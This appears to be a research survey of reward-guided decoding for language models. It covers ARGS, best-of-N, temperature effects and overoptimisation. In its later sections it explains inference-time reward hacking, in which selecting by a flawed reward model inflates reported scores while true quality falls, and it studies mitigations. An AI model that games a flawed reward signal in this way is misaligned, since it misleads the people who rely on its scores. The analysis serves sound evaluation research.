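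Of the four ordinary rules, greedy decoding has the highest reward and the lowest diversity on both models, and top-p has the lowest reward on both. Top-k scores about a quarter of a point lower on reward than greedy decoding, but its text is much less repetitive. On the fine-tuned model, these three rules are within 0.01 of each other on coherence, and contrastive search is clearly lower. Contrastive search penalizes similarity to earlier tokens, including those in the prompt, so it may push the text off topic as well as reduce repetition.

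The gap between top-k and top-p is hard to interpret. Top-k ran at temperature 0.7, but the paper lists no temperature for top-p, which normally means 1. The difference in reward may therefore come from the temperature rather than the truncation rule. The table also has no row for plain sampling, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of truncation.

All six decoding rules are on the Pareto front for the fine-tuned model, but only ARGS-greedy, ARGS-stochastic and top-p are on it for the original model. On the original model, ARGS-greedy beats greedy decoding on all three scores. ARGS-stochastic beats contrastive search on all three, and it beats top-k on reward and diversity and ties with it on coherence. Top-p stays on the front because it has the highest diversity.

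Fine-tuning affected reward more than the choice of decoding rule did. It raised the reward of greedy decoding by 1.75 points, while ARGS-greedy added 1.14 points on the fine-tuned model and 1.05 on the original. Even with ARGS, the original model scored lower than the fine-tuned model did with its worst decoding rule.

The ARGS paper's abstract reports a reward gain of 19.56% over greedy decoding, while the table gives 19.9% and the text beside it gives 18%. None of these percentages means much, because a reward scale has no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every reward would shrink the gain to 7.2%. The difference of 1.14 points is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer the higher-scoring of two responses that far apart about 76% of the time. The comparison also favors ARGS, because the same reward model guides its decoding and scores its output.

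Khanov and colleagues found that average reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell. Coherence stayed close to that of greedy decoding at weights of 0.5 and 1 but dropped at large weights. They suggest that a high $w$ favours short-term reward. This is plausible, since a very large $w$ makes ARGS ignore differences in probability among the $k$ candidates and choose the unfinished text with the highest reward, which does not always lead to the best response. Considering 40 candidates instead of 10 made little difference.

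A smaller experiment compared ARGS-greedy with preference training. It used OPT-1.3b and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, another public collection of ranked pairs.

| Method | Reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS-greedy | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

ARGS comes first on all three scores, but the trained models seem degraded. A response would score 0.096 on diversity if only 46% of its 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams were distinct at each length, which suggests severe repetition. The DPO run may have changed the model too aggressively, since its learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was $5 \times 10^{-5}$. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaMA-7B model with DPO at a fiftieth of that rate. The ARGS result shows that the method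 can match one particular set of training runs on a small model, but it is weak evidence that decoding can replace preference training in general.

Later papers on reward-guided decoding are hard to add to these tables. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) also reports reward, diversity and coherence, but it defines coherence as the similarity between neighbouring sentences and measures diversity using only 2-grams. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) keeps the ARGS definitions, but its method does not always beat the alternatives on diversity and coherence. The paper's explanation is that reward models may not prioritise either.

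### GPT-4 ranked the rules differently

Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare ARGS-greedy with each ordinary rule on 300 test prompts. They randomised the order of the two responses, and GPT-4 scored each from 1 to 10. They published the percentage of prompts on which ARGS won or tied. The last two columns below are calculated from that percentage.

| Opponent | ARGS lead in average reward | ARGS wins or ties | ARGS losses | Ties that would mean more losses than wins |
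|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.14 | 64.33% | 107 | 87 or more |
| Top-k | 1.40 | 54.33% | 137 | 27 or more |
| Top-p | 1.76 | 55.33% | 134 | 33 or more |
| Contrastive | 1.63 | 62.00% | 114 | 73 or more |

In GPT-4's comparisons, ARGS did best against greedy decoding and worst against top-k. If GPT-4's judgments matched the reward model's scores, ARGS would have done worst against greedy decoding, which is closest to it in reward. With 300 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the results against top-k and top-p are compatible with an even split. The ten-point gap between the greedy and top-k results is too large to put down to chance alone, since the margin on the difference is about 8 points even if we treat the two comparisons as independent samples.

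Counting ties as successes may overstate ARGS's record. Against top-k, ARGS won or tied 163 times and lost 137 times, so if at least 27 of those were ties, it lost more often than it won. The paper does not report the number of ties, but two whole-number scores out of ten can easily be equal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.40 points in a single pair should give an 80% preference. The average over many pairs with different gaps would be lower, but 54% with ties included is still a poor match.

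The instructions to GPT-4 may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-4 was told to consider the "level of detail" of each response, and several of the greedy responses printed in the paper are short requests for clarification. For example, when a person asked which materials to look for in a lightly insulated, weather-resistant winter glove, greedy decoding produced "I'm not sure I understand the question", followed by a request to explain what a winter glove is.

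The ARGS-greedy response does answer, recommending leather gloves, but then praises them in seven consecutive sentences that begin "They are also", six of them with "They are also very". It describes the gloves as durable three times, and as warm, breathable and versatile twice each. It never discusses insulation, which was part of the question.

The diversity scores of these two replies are instructive. With words as tokens and punctuation left out, the ARGS reply has 65 distinct 2-grams out of 94, 78 distinct 3-grams out of 93, and 86 distinct 4-grams out of 92, so its score is

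$$\frac{65}{94} \times \frac{78}{93} \times \frac{86}{92} \approx 0.54$$

This diversity score is below the ARGS-greedy average of 0.670, though not alarmingly, because each sentence changes the adjective and creates new n-grams. The greedy reply is useless but scores a perfect 1 because it repeats no pair of words. Short replies leave little room for repetition, so a decoding rule's average diversity depends partly on the length of its responses, which the ARGS table does not give.

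### Greedy decoding on other tasks

Before chatbots became common, researchers had found that the best decoding rule depends on the task. In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) collected human ratings for several kinds of text, with five raters for each of 200 examples per rule. For dialogue, the mean ratings on an eight-point scale were 4.66 for greedy decoding, 4.23 for top-k, 3.91 for top-p and 3.33 for plain sampling. Greedy, top-k and top-p rank in the same order on the ARGS reward, and HH-RLHF also consists of dialogue.

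The result was the opposite for stories. With a medium-sized GPT-2, greedy decoding fell into a repeating loop in 98% of stories, compared with 5.7% for top-p and 0.5% for top-k. For nearly every prompt, the best story from greedy decoding or beam search ranked below the worst story from a sampling method. Wiher and colleagues also found that more diverse methods produced worse translations and summaries but better stories. Diversity therefore trades off against quality only in some tasks.

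The choice of decoding rule matters less for aligned models. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 decoding rules on Llama 2 and its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat. The table gives some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter models. The news scores use MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing.

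| Task | Model | Greedy | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 2 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 2 Chat | 24.8 | 24.4 | 24.3 |
| Programming (MBPP) | Llama 2 | 17.8 | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| Programming (MBPP) | Llama 2 Chat | 17.2 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| News continuation (Wikinews) | Llama 2 | 40.1 | 96.5 | 95.2 |
| News continuation (Wikinews) | Llama 2 Chat | 58.3 | 79.7 | 76.8 |
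| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | Llama 2 Chat | 76.4 | 77.4 | 78.0 |

Across all 14 rules, the standard deviation of the mathematics scores was 23% of their mean for Llama 2, 6% for Llama 2 Chat and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter chat model. The main reason seems to be that the aligned model is more certain of its next token. The entropy of its predictions on news text was less than a quarter of the unaligned model's, so the rules usually choose the same token. The aligned model also repeats itself less under greedy decoding.

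Shi and colleagues tuned each decoding rule separately for each task, which favours rules with adjustable settings. When they used one setting for all tasks, the normalised performance of temperature sampling fell by 11.6% on Llama 2 and by 3.9% on Llama 2 Chat. Temperature sampling often did best at temperatures of 0.1 or 0.2, where it is almost the same as greedy decoding.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the tuning problem by comparing greedy decoding with plain sampling on seven aligned models. Every model did better with greedy decoding on school mathematics and programming. The programming gap was often large. Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of the problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling, while GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the comparison, scored only 5.5 points lower with sampling.

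On AlpacaEval, however, sampling did better than greedy decoding for six of the seven models. The advantage was mostly small compared with the variation between sampling runs, and it exceeded two standard deviations only for Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, greedy decoding did better for six of the seven. Song and colleagues note that half of the AlpacaEval prompts ask for information, while more than half of the Arena-Hard prompts involve programming. They also consider the AlpacaEval prompts easier.

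These results make it less surprising that GPT-4 disagreed with the reward model in the ARGS study. When another language model judges answers to everyday questions, sampled responses can score as well as greedy ones or slightly better. Greedy decoding is most clearly better on tasks where one wrong token can ruin a solution.

Accuracy can also mislead, because a response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In an example from Song and colleagues, a boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class he attends. He must attend at least six, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B answered 4 with greedy decoding, whereas 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. But the greedy response got 4 by subtracting the $6 price of a class from the number 10, which makes no sense.

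Greedy decoding makes some reasoning models repeat themselves endlessly, which can also cancel its advantage on mathematics. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 61.7% of a set of problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 12.7% and 31.5%. Greedy scores can also be unstable. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill's accuracy varied between training runs by at most 1 point with sampling, but by 2.7 to 9.6 points with greedy decoding.

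### What a higher temperature costs

Janiak and colleagues held the decoding rule fixed and changed the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0. They trained the same LLaMA-7B model with several preference methods, including KTO, which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. They used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge whether each response was at least as factual and as concise as a reference answer, and measured across-response diversity on 16 responses per prompt.

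| Training | Diversity, T = 0.1 | Diversity, T = 1.0 | Factuality, T = 0.1 | Factuality, T = 1.0 | Conciseness, T = 0.1 | Conciseness, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.135 | 0.469 | 76.1% | 74.0% | 66.3% | 61.2% |
| DPO | 0.152 | 0.474 | 77.9% | 76.5% | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| KTO | 0.162 | 0.459 | 78.3% | 79.7% | 43.0% | 40.1% |

At temperature 1, these models' diversity roughly tripled, while factuality changed by about 2 points or less, which is within the margin of error for a test set of 1,033 prompts. Judged quality fell only slightly, mainly because responses became less concise.

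The paper describes its diversity score as the average of three measures, but the printed numbers equal the average of only two, one based on embeddings and one on n-grams. Its tables also list PPO's conciseness at the lower temperature as 64% in one place and 31% in another, so the comparison above omits PPO.

The same study shows that variety can improve quality when a reward model selects among the responses. On one set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer 91% of the time at both temperature 0.1 and temperature 1.0. When a reward model chose the best of 16 responses, the rate fell to 88% at temperature 0.1 and 74% at temperature 1.0. At the lower temperature, the 16 responses are nearly the same, so the reward model has little to choose from.

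On a newer model, lowering the temperature reduced variety more than mild truncation did. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer each of 200 questions ten times and grouped answers that shared many 2-grams. Plain sampling produced 3.58 groups per question on average. Top-p at 0.9 lowered this to 3.40, and a temperature of 0.7 lowered it to 2.96.

Within-response diversity behaves differently. *p-less Sampling* (2025) measured it in answers to science questions, using the n-gram score from the ARGS study. At temperatures up to 1, every decoding rule scored between 0.62 and 0.64. At temperature 2, top-p scored 1.00, the maximum, but the higher diversity at such temperatures came with lower accuracy. A very high score can be a sign of incoherent text, because random words rarely repeat.

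The temperature at which text becomes incoherent depends on the model. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, some released in 2026. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. Post-training plays a part, since Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38, although they share a base model.

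For the six fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but wrong answers did not become more common. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled a sample of the texts without knowing the temperature. Among the Llama-3.1 responses that were cut off, it classed every one generated at temperature 1.3 as degenerate and every one generated at 0.7 as coherent but too long.

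Truncation helped only where such damage had occurred. At temperature 1.3, every truncation rule improved the fragile models, and the best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, no rule improved on plain temperature sampling for the models that had kept their accuracy. With only 50 questions per task, La Rosa cannot rule out a gain of up to 9 points, but almost all the measured differences were under 3 points. If reward behaves like accuracy, which is uncertain, the difference between top-k and top-p in the ARGS table is probably due more to temperature than to truncation.

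Larger commercial models seem to tolerate a wide range of temperatures. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 models on writing programs that build 3D objects. For the Flash and Pro versions, quality was statistically indistinguishable at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, and worst at 2.0. But greedy decoding had a drawback for the smaller Flash Lite, which produced about 63,000 tokens of reasoning per object.

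Newer comparisons that measure preference reward, rather than accuracy or object quality, focus on its trade-off with diversity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted average reward against diversity for a DPO model. Quality fell quickly at temperatures above 1, where top-k, top-p and min-p could improve the trade-off. A model trained with an entropy bonus always matched or beat the DPO model with an adjusted temperature. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found something similar at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its models, trained to produce responses that are both good and different from one another, had higher rewards and more distinct answers across a range of temperatures than models from standard reinforcement learning. Training can therefore move the whole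 Pareto front on which a decoding rule selects a point.

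## When does a higher average reward stop meaning better text?

Average reward is the mean score that a particular reward model gives to a decoding rule's responses. If that model predicts people's choices accurately, people will tend to prefer responses from the rule with the higher average. The reward model in the ARGS experiments matched the human choice on about three quarters of held-out pairs, so its scores are informative about human preferences. But those pairs came from the same dataset as its training data. A decoding rule that searches for high rewards produces different responses, and the model may be less accurate on them.

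### What an average leaves out

Average reward can rise even as the worst answers become more common. In the five-answer example, a system that gave D 90% of the time and E 10% of the time would have an expected reward of 2.30, compared with 1.30 for plain sampling, but it would give E, the worst answer, twice as often. Where bad answers do real harm, the share of responses below some threshold is a more useful measure than the mean.

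Average rewards are not comparable across reward models or across sets of prompts. A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes no prediction. These constants cancel when we compare two decoding rules on the same prompts with the same reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes different reward models easier to compare by shifting each one's scores so that the starting language model averages zero.

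Reward models also respond to things other than quality. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, note that they favour certain formatting and surface patterns that need not go with correct reasoning. Length could work the same way if annotators tended to pick the longer of two answers. To see how much this matters, let a score $\hat r$ be the sum of quality $X$ and an unrelated style bonus $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of a response with that score:

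$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat r] = \hat r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If style varies as much as quality, only one point of a two-point gain in reward comes from quality. Reporting average length alongside average reward would be a simple first check. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, the DPO model was concise less often than the fine-tuned one, which is consistent with preference data favouring longer answers but does not prove it.

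It is also unclear how well reward models score responses that people would rate about equally. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response, the training loss is lowest when the rewards differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero for an even split. But preference data often has only one vote per pair. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the reward gap grows in favor of the chosen response, and the model can learn that the two were about equally good only from similar pairs with the opposite vote.

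Near-ties seem to be common. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score 300,000 pairs of responses, each pair from the same language model. When they converted the reward differences into Bradley-Terry probabilities and sampled preferences from them, 33.6% favored the lower-scoring response. Even with a reward model this large, the average preference was only about two to one. This doesn't show whether people are equally divided on those pairs. A direct test would collect several human votes on each pair and check whether the reward gap is smaller where the votes split.

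### How best-of-N works

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model during decoding. The language model independently samples $N$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring response. Best-of-N scores only complete responses, whereas ARGS scores every candidate token. The drawback is that the language model must write $N$ responses for every one the system returns.

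To find how often each answer wins, arrange the answers from lowest reward to highest. Let $F(y)$ be the total probability of all answers up to and including $y$, and let $y^-$ be the answer just below it. All $N$ samples fall at or below $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, so the chance that $y$ wins is

$$P_N(y) = F(y)^N - F(y^-)^N$$

In the five-answer example, best-of-$N$ with $N = 2$ returns E only if the model draws it twice, which happens 0.25% of the time. It returns A, C, B and D 20%, 22%, 38.75% and 19% of the time, respectively. The expected reward is 1.87 and the effective number of answers is 3.87, both higher than with top-p at 0.9. A larger $N$ reduces variety further. At $N = 16$, the expected reward rises to 2.81, but the effective number of answers falls to 1.63.

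The KL divergence between the winning responses and the model that wrote the samples has a well-known formula. Replace each response's reward by its percentile $u$, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when no two responses tie. The highest of $N$ percentiles has density $N u^{N-1}$, and the average logarithm of that density is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 0.19 for $N = 2$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$. The formula is exact only if ties never happen, which requires each response to have a negligible probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound. In the five-answer example, the true divergence at $N = 2$ is 0.17. The true divergence there cannot exceed $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for any $N$, because D has a probability of 10%, whereas the formula grows without limit. The gap between the formula and the true divergence matters for short answers and for aligned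 models at low temperatures. If a model gives the same response every time, best-of-N changes nothing, however large $N$ is.

### Overoptimisation

These calculations assume that the reward model is right. Suppose it makes one mistake and gives E a reward of 4 instead of −4. If we draw two different answers at random, the model still ranks them correctly 87% of the time, which is better than the ARGS reward model did on its test pairs. The table shows how this mistake affects best-of-N.

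| N | True reward with a correct reward model | Average reported by the faulty model | True reward with the faulty model | Chance of E with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 1.34 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.23 | 2.59 | 1.10 | 19% |
| 8 | 2.55 | 3.06 | 0.36 | 34% |
| 16 | 2.81 | 3.49 | −0.99 | 56% |

With the faulty model, the true reward rises slightly and then collapses, while the reported average keeps rising. Researchers call this collapse overoptimisation or reward hacking. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The more responses best-of-N compares, the more likely the winner is to have an inflated score.

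Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement in 2022 with GPT-3 models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. Best-of-N then selected responses by proxy reward, and the researchers recorded the gold reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

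$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. They chose this formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If a proxy worked best at $N = 20$, the benefit would be gone by about $N = 9{,}700$. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The style formula above cannot produce such a decline, because under that formula a higher score always brings some gain in quality. The proxies' errors must therefore have been worse than independent, normally distributed noise.

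Reinforcement learning against the same proxies needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to raise the gold reward, and also to lower it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a KL divergence of at most $K$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant to any one prompt, the gain over the starting model cannot exceed

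$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the second term, only more data can raise this limit. For best-of-N, this happens when $N$ is a few times the number of relevant comparisons. Because of the logarithm, the limit rises very slowly as data is added. Doubling it from its level at a thousand relevant comparisons would take trillions of them.

They tested the rule with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses. The peak gold reward grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain $\log M$ fitted that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, so the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger ones. Both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues use another reward model's output as the "true" reward, so they measure how a small model diverges from a large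 one and cannot detect mistakes that the large model shares with its own training data.

### Softer selection and penalties

One response to overoptimisation is to select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N also draws $N$ responses, but it then picks response $i$ at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda \hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda \hat r_j}}$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's score. At $\lambda = 0$ every response has the same chance, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues show that the true reward changes with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. This is the same kind of rule as the one for temperature, with the reward model's score in place of the log-probability. The best $\lambda$ is the one at which the covariance reaches zero.

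In the example with the faulty model, the covariance at $\lambda = 0$ is −0.26, so even very gentle selection lowers the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues first convert the scores to percentiles, which limits the effect of any one inflated score. After this conversion, the covariance is slightly positive, at about 0.02.

They also prove that, for best-of-N, the true reward has at most one turning point as $N$ grows. They say this shows that reward hacking is inevitable, but the theorem also allows the true reward to keep rising. Finding the turning point requires a sample of true rewards, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge. In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top 5%. From about $N = 50$ onwards, soft best-of-N with the best $\lambda$ had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N.

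Softening does not always work so well. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding constraint violations, and the paper calls the method a "modest mitigation".

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, change how quickly the weight of a response grows with its score. Under the ideal aligned model that weight grows exponentially, so with $\beta = 0.5$ an overestimate of two points multiplies a response's chance by about 55. Their method samples approximately from

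$$q(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \eta}{\beta}\right)$$

where the threshold $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above the threshold, the weight grows only in a straight line.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can fully avoid the effects of the reward model's errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the scores on ordinary responses, and suppose that only one response in a hundred is good. In the worst case, any method then falls short of always giving a good response by at least $2.5\varepsilon$. The shortfall grows as good responses become rarer, because the method has to search among rarer responses, whose individual scores can be very wrong even when the average error is small.

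In their experiments, the effect of best-of-N depended heavily on the quality of the reward model. They applied it with $N = 8{,}192$ to Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on school mathematics problems. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response. With the other three, it raised accuracy by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. With the same four reward models, in the same order, the new method raised accuracy by 0.9%, 5.6%, 12.0% and 12.4%. It therefore improves on best-of-N when the reward model is weak, but not when it is strong. The researchers used the best value of $\beta$ for each case, which slightly overstates their method's performance.

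Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any response that looks unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The prediction is poor for responses unlike its training data, so they use the size of the error as the penalty. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at its best $N$ and at $N = 512$. The penalty network was trained only on school mathematics.

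| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty limits the decline. More surprisingly, the last column shows that on the two harder sets, choosing the most typical response without considering reward worked better than any use of the reward model. Much of the improvement on those sets may come from relying less on a reward model unsuited to the task.

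### Rewards for unfinished responses

Best-of-N at least uses the reward model as it was trained, to score complete responses, but ARGS uses it to score partial ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley-Terry training on complete responses allows any score for a partial response. Partial responses never appear in the loss, so two reward models can agree on every complete response and still disagree on every partial one. In the paper's extreme case, every partial response scores zero, so ARGS would choose every token before the last as if it had no reward model.

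The theorem describes what the loss permits, which may be far from what happens in practice. A reward model uses the same weights for short and long texts, so what it learns from complete responses may carry over to their beginnings. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested this on 50 prompts by scoring responses after each of several blocks of tokens, and reports that the correlation between partial and final reward rose steadily with each block.

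The ideal aligned model shows what a partial score ought to measure. Its next-token probabilities are

$$\pi^*(v \mid x, y_{<j}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<j}) \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{<j}, v\big]$$

where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response after token $v$. Suppose that one token always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. With $\beta = 1$, the expectations are 2.72 and 4.19, so the ideal aligned model favours the second token even though the average rewards are equal. A token's value depends on what can follow it, and nobody can enumerate every continuation.

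In their method, PARGS, Rashid and colleagues approximate this value by training the reward model on the beginnings of responses. They cut both responses in a preference pair at the same token and keep the original label. The label may not fit the shortened pair, since the first few words of a good response may be no better than those of a bad one. With enough data, though, the difference between two partial scores gives the probability that a response with the first beginning will beat a response with the second. This probability applies to continuations like those in the preference data, and the language model in use may continue differently. Rashid and colleagues also show that PARGS doesn't reproduce the ideal aligned model exactly, because each length of beginning implies a slightly different one.

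Another approach keeps the ordinary reward model and chooses better places to stop. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce CARDS, which ends a segment when the entropy of the next token rises above a threshold. Language models tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase and less certain at the start of a new one, so the segments are usually complete units of meaning. CARDS then scores the text so far. If the score reaches a target, it keeps the segment. If not, it keeps the segment with probability

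$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the target, and otherwise samples a new one. With $\beta = 0.5$, a segment that misses the target by one point survives about 14% of the time. The target rises as the response gets longer.

On HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues found that rewards for these segments were nearly as accurate as rewards for complete responses, and correlated more strongly with the final reward than rewards for fixed-length pieces did. They report that CARDS takes about 70% less decoding time than existing methods. CARDS stops searching once a segment's reward reaches a target. This might make it less prone to overoptimisation than a method that always picks the highest-scoring candidate, although a high enough target would remove the difference.

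*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) combines several aligned models, each trained for different preferences. At every token, it estimates the reward the finished response would receive after each model's choice, and takes the token from the model with the highest estimate. The reward of the completed text is the right quantity to target, but the result depends on how good the estimate is.

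### Who should score the result?

A reward model's scores are a poor measure of quality for responses that were chosen using the same model. In the table for the faulty model, the reported average rises at every step, so anyone relying on that average would choose $N = 16$, the worst setting shown. The same objection applies to the ARGS results.

The easiest remedy is to score the text with a second reward model that is not used in decoding. Rashid and colleagues scored PARGS this way, using a model trained on complete responses. The table shows average rewards over 100 prompts for three tasks, each with its own language model. Best-of-N chose from ten responses, and the standard errors are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

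| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | General instructions (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS has a clear lead over ARGS only on summaries. On the other two tasks, best-of-10 is far ahead of both. If the scoring model also selected the winners for best-of-10, the comparison unfairly favors it, but best-of-10 also beat PARGS in GPT-4's evaluations of those tasks, by 53% to 36% on dialogue and 52% to 29% on general instructions. Best-of-10 adds nine times the computation of a single response, while PARGS adds about half with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a much smaller reward model.

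Rashid and colleagues also measured diversity on UltraFeedback by comparing ten responses to each of 50 prompts. The average ROUGE-L overlap, where lower means more varied, was 0.203 for PARGS, 0.206 for DPO and 0.230 for top-k. At least in this test, guidance by a reward model did not make the responses more alike.

A second reward model helps less if it was trained on the same data as the first, because both may have the same biases. Human or model judges are more independent, and they often disagree with the rewards. On dialogue, PARGS and DPO differ by only 0.09 in average reward, well within the margin of error, yet GPT-4 rated DPO better in 59% of comparisons and PARGS better in 27%. In the ARGS study, GPT-4 also ranked the ordinary decoding rules differently from the reward model. Model judges have biases too, so such a disagreement doesn't show whether the judge or the reward model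 is wrong. On UltraFeedback, human raters did agree with the rewards in ranking PARGS above ARGS and DPO.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* makes a similar comparison for AdaSearch, which builds a response in blocks, samples several candidates for each block, and keeps the one with the highest reward. The best version takes many samples for the first block and fewer for later ones, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1, because rewards vary most at the start. Their variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. But partial rewards also predict the final reward least well at the start, where AdaSearch takes the most samples.

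The table gives results for DeepSeek-7B, with AdaSearch and best-of-30 using the same computing budget. Coherence here means similarity between neighbouring sentences. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred a method's response to one from ordinary decoding.

| Task | Method | Reward | Diversity | Coherence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | Ordinary decoding | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.35 | – |
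| Harmless answers | Best-of-30 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 78.0% |
| Harmless answers | AdaSearch | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 86.9% |
| Positive film reviews | Ordinary decoding | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.35 | – |
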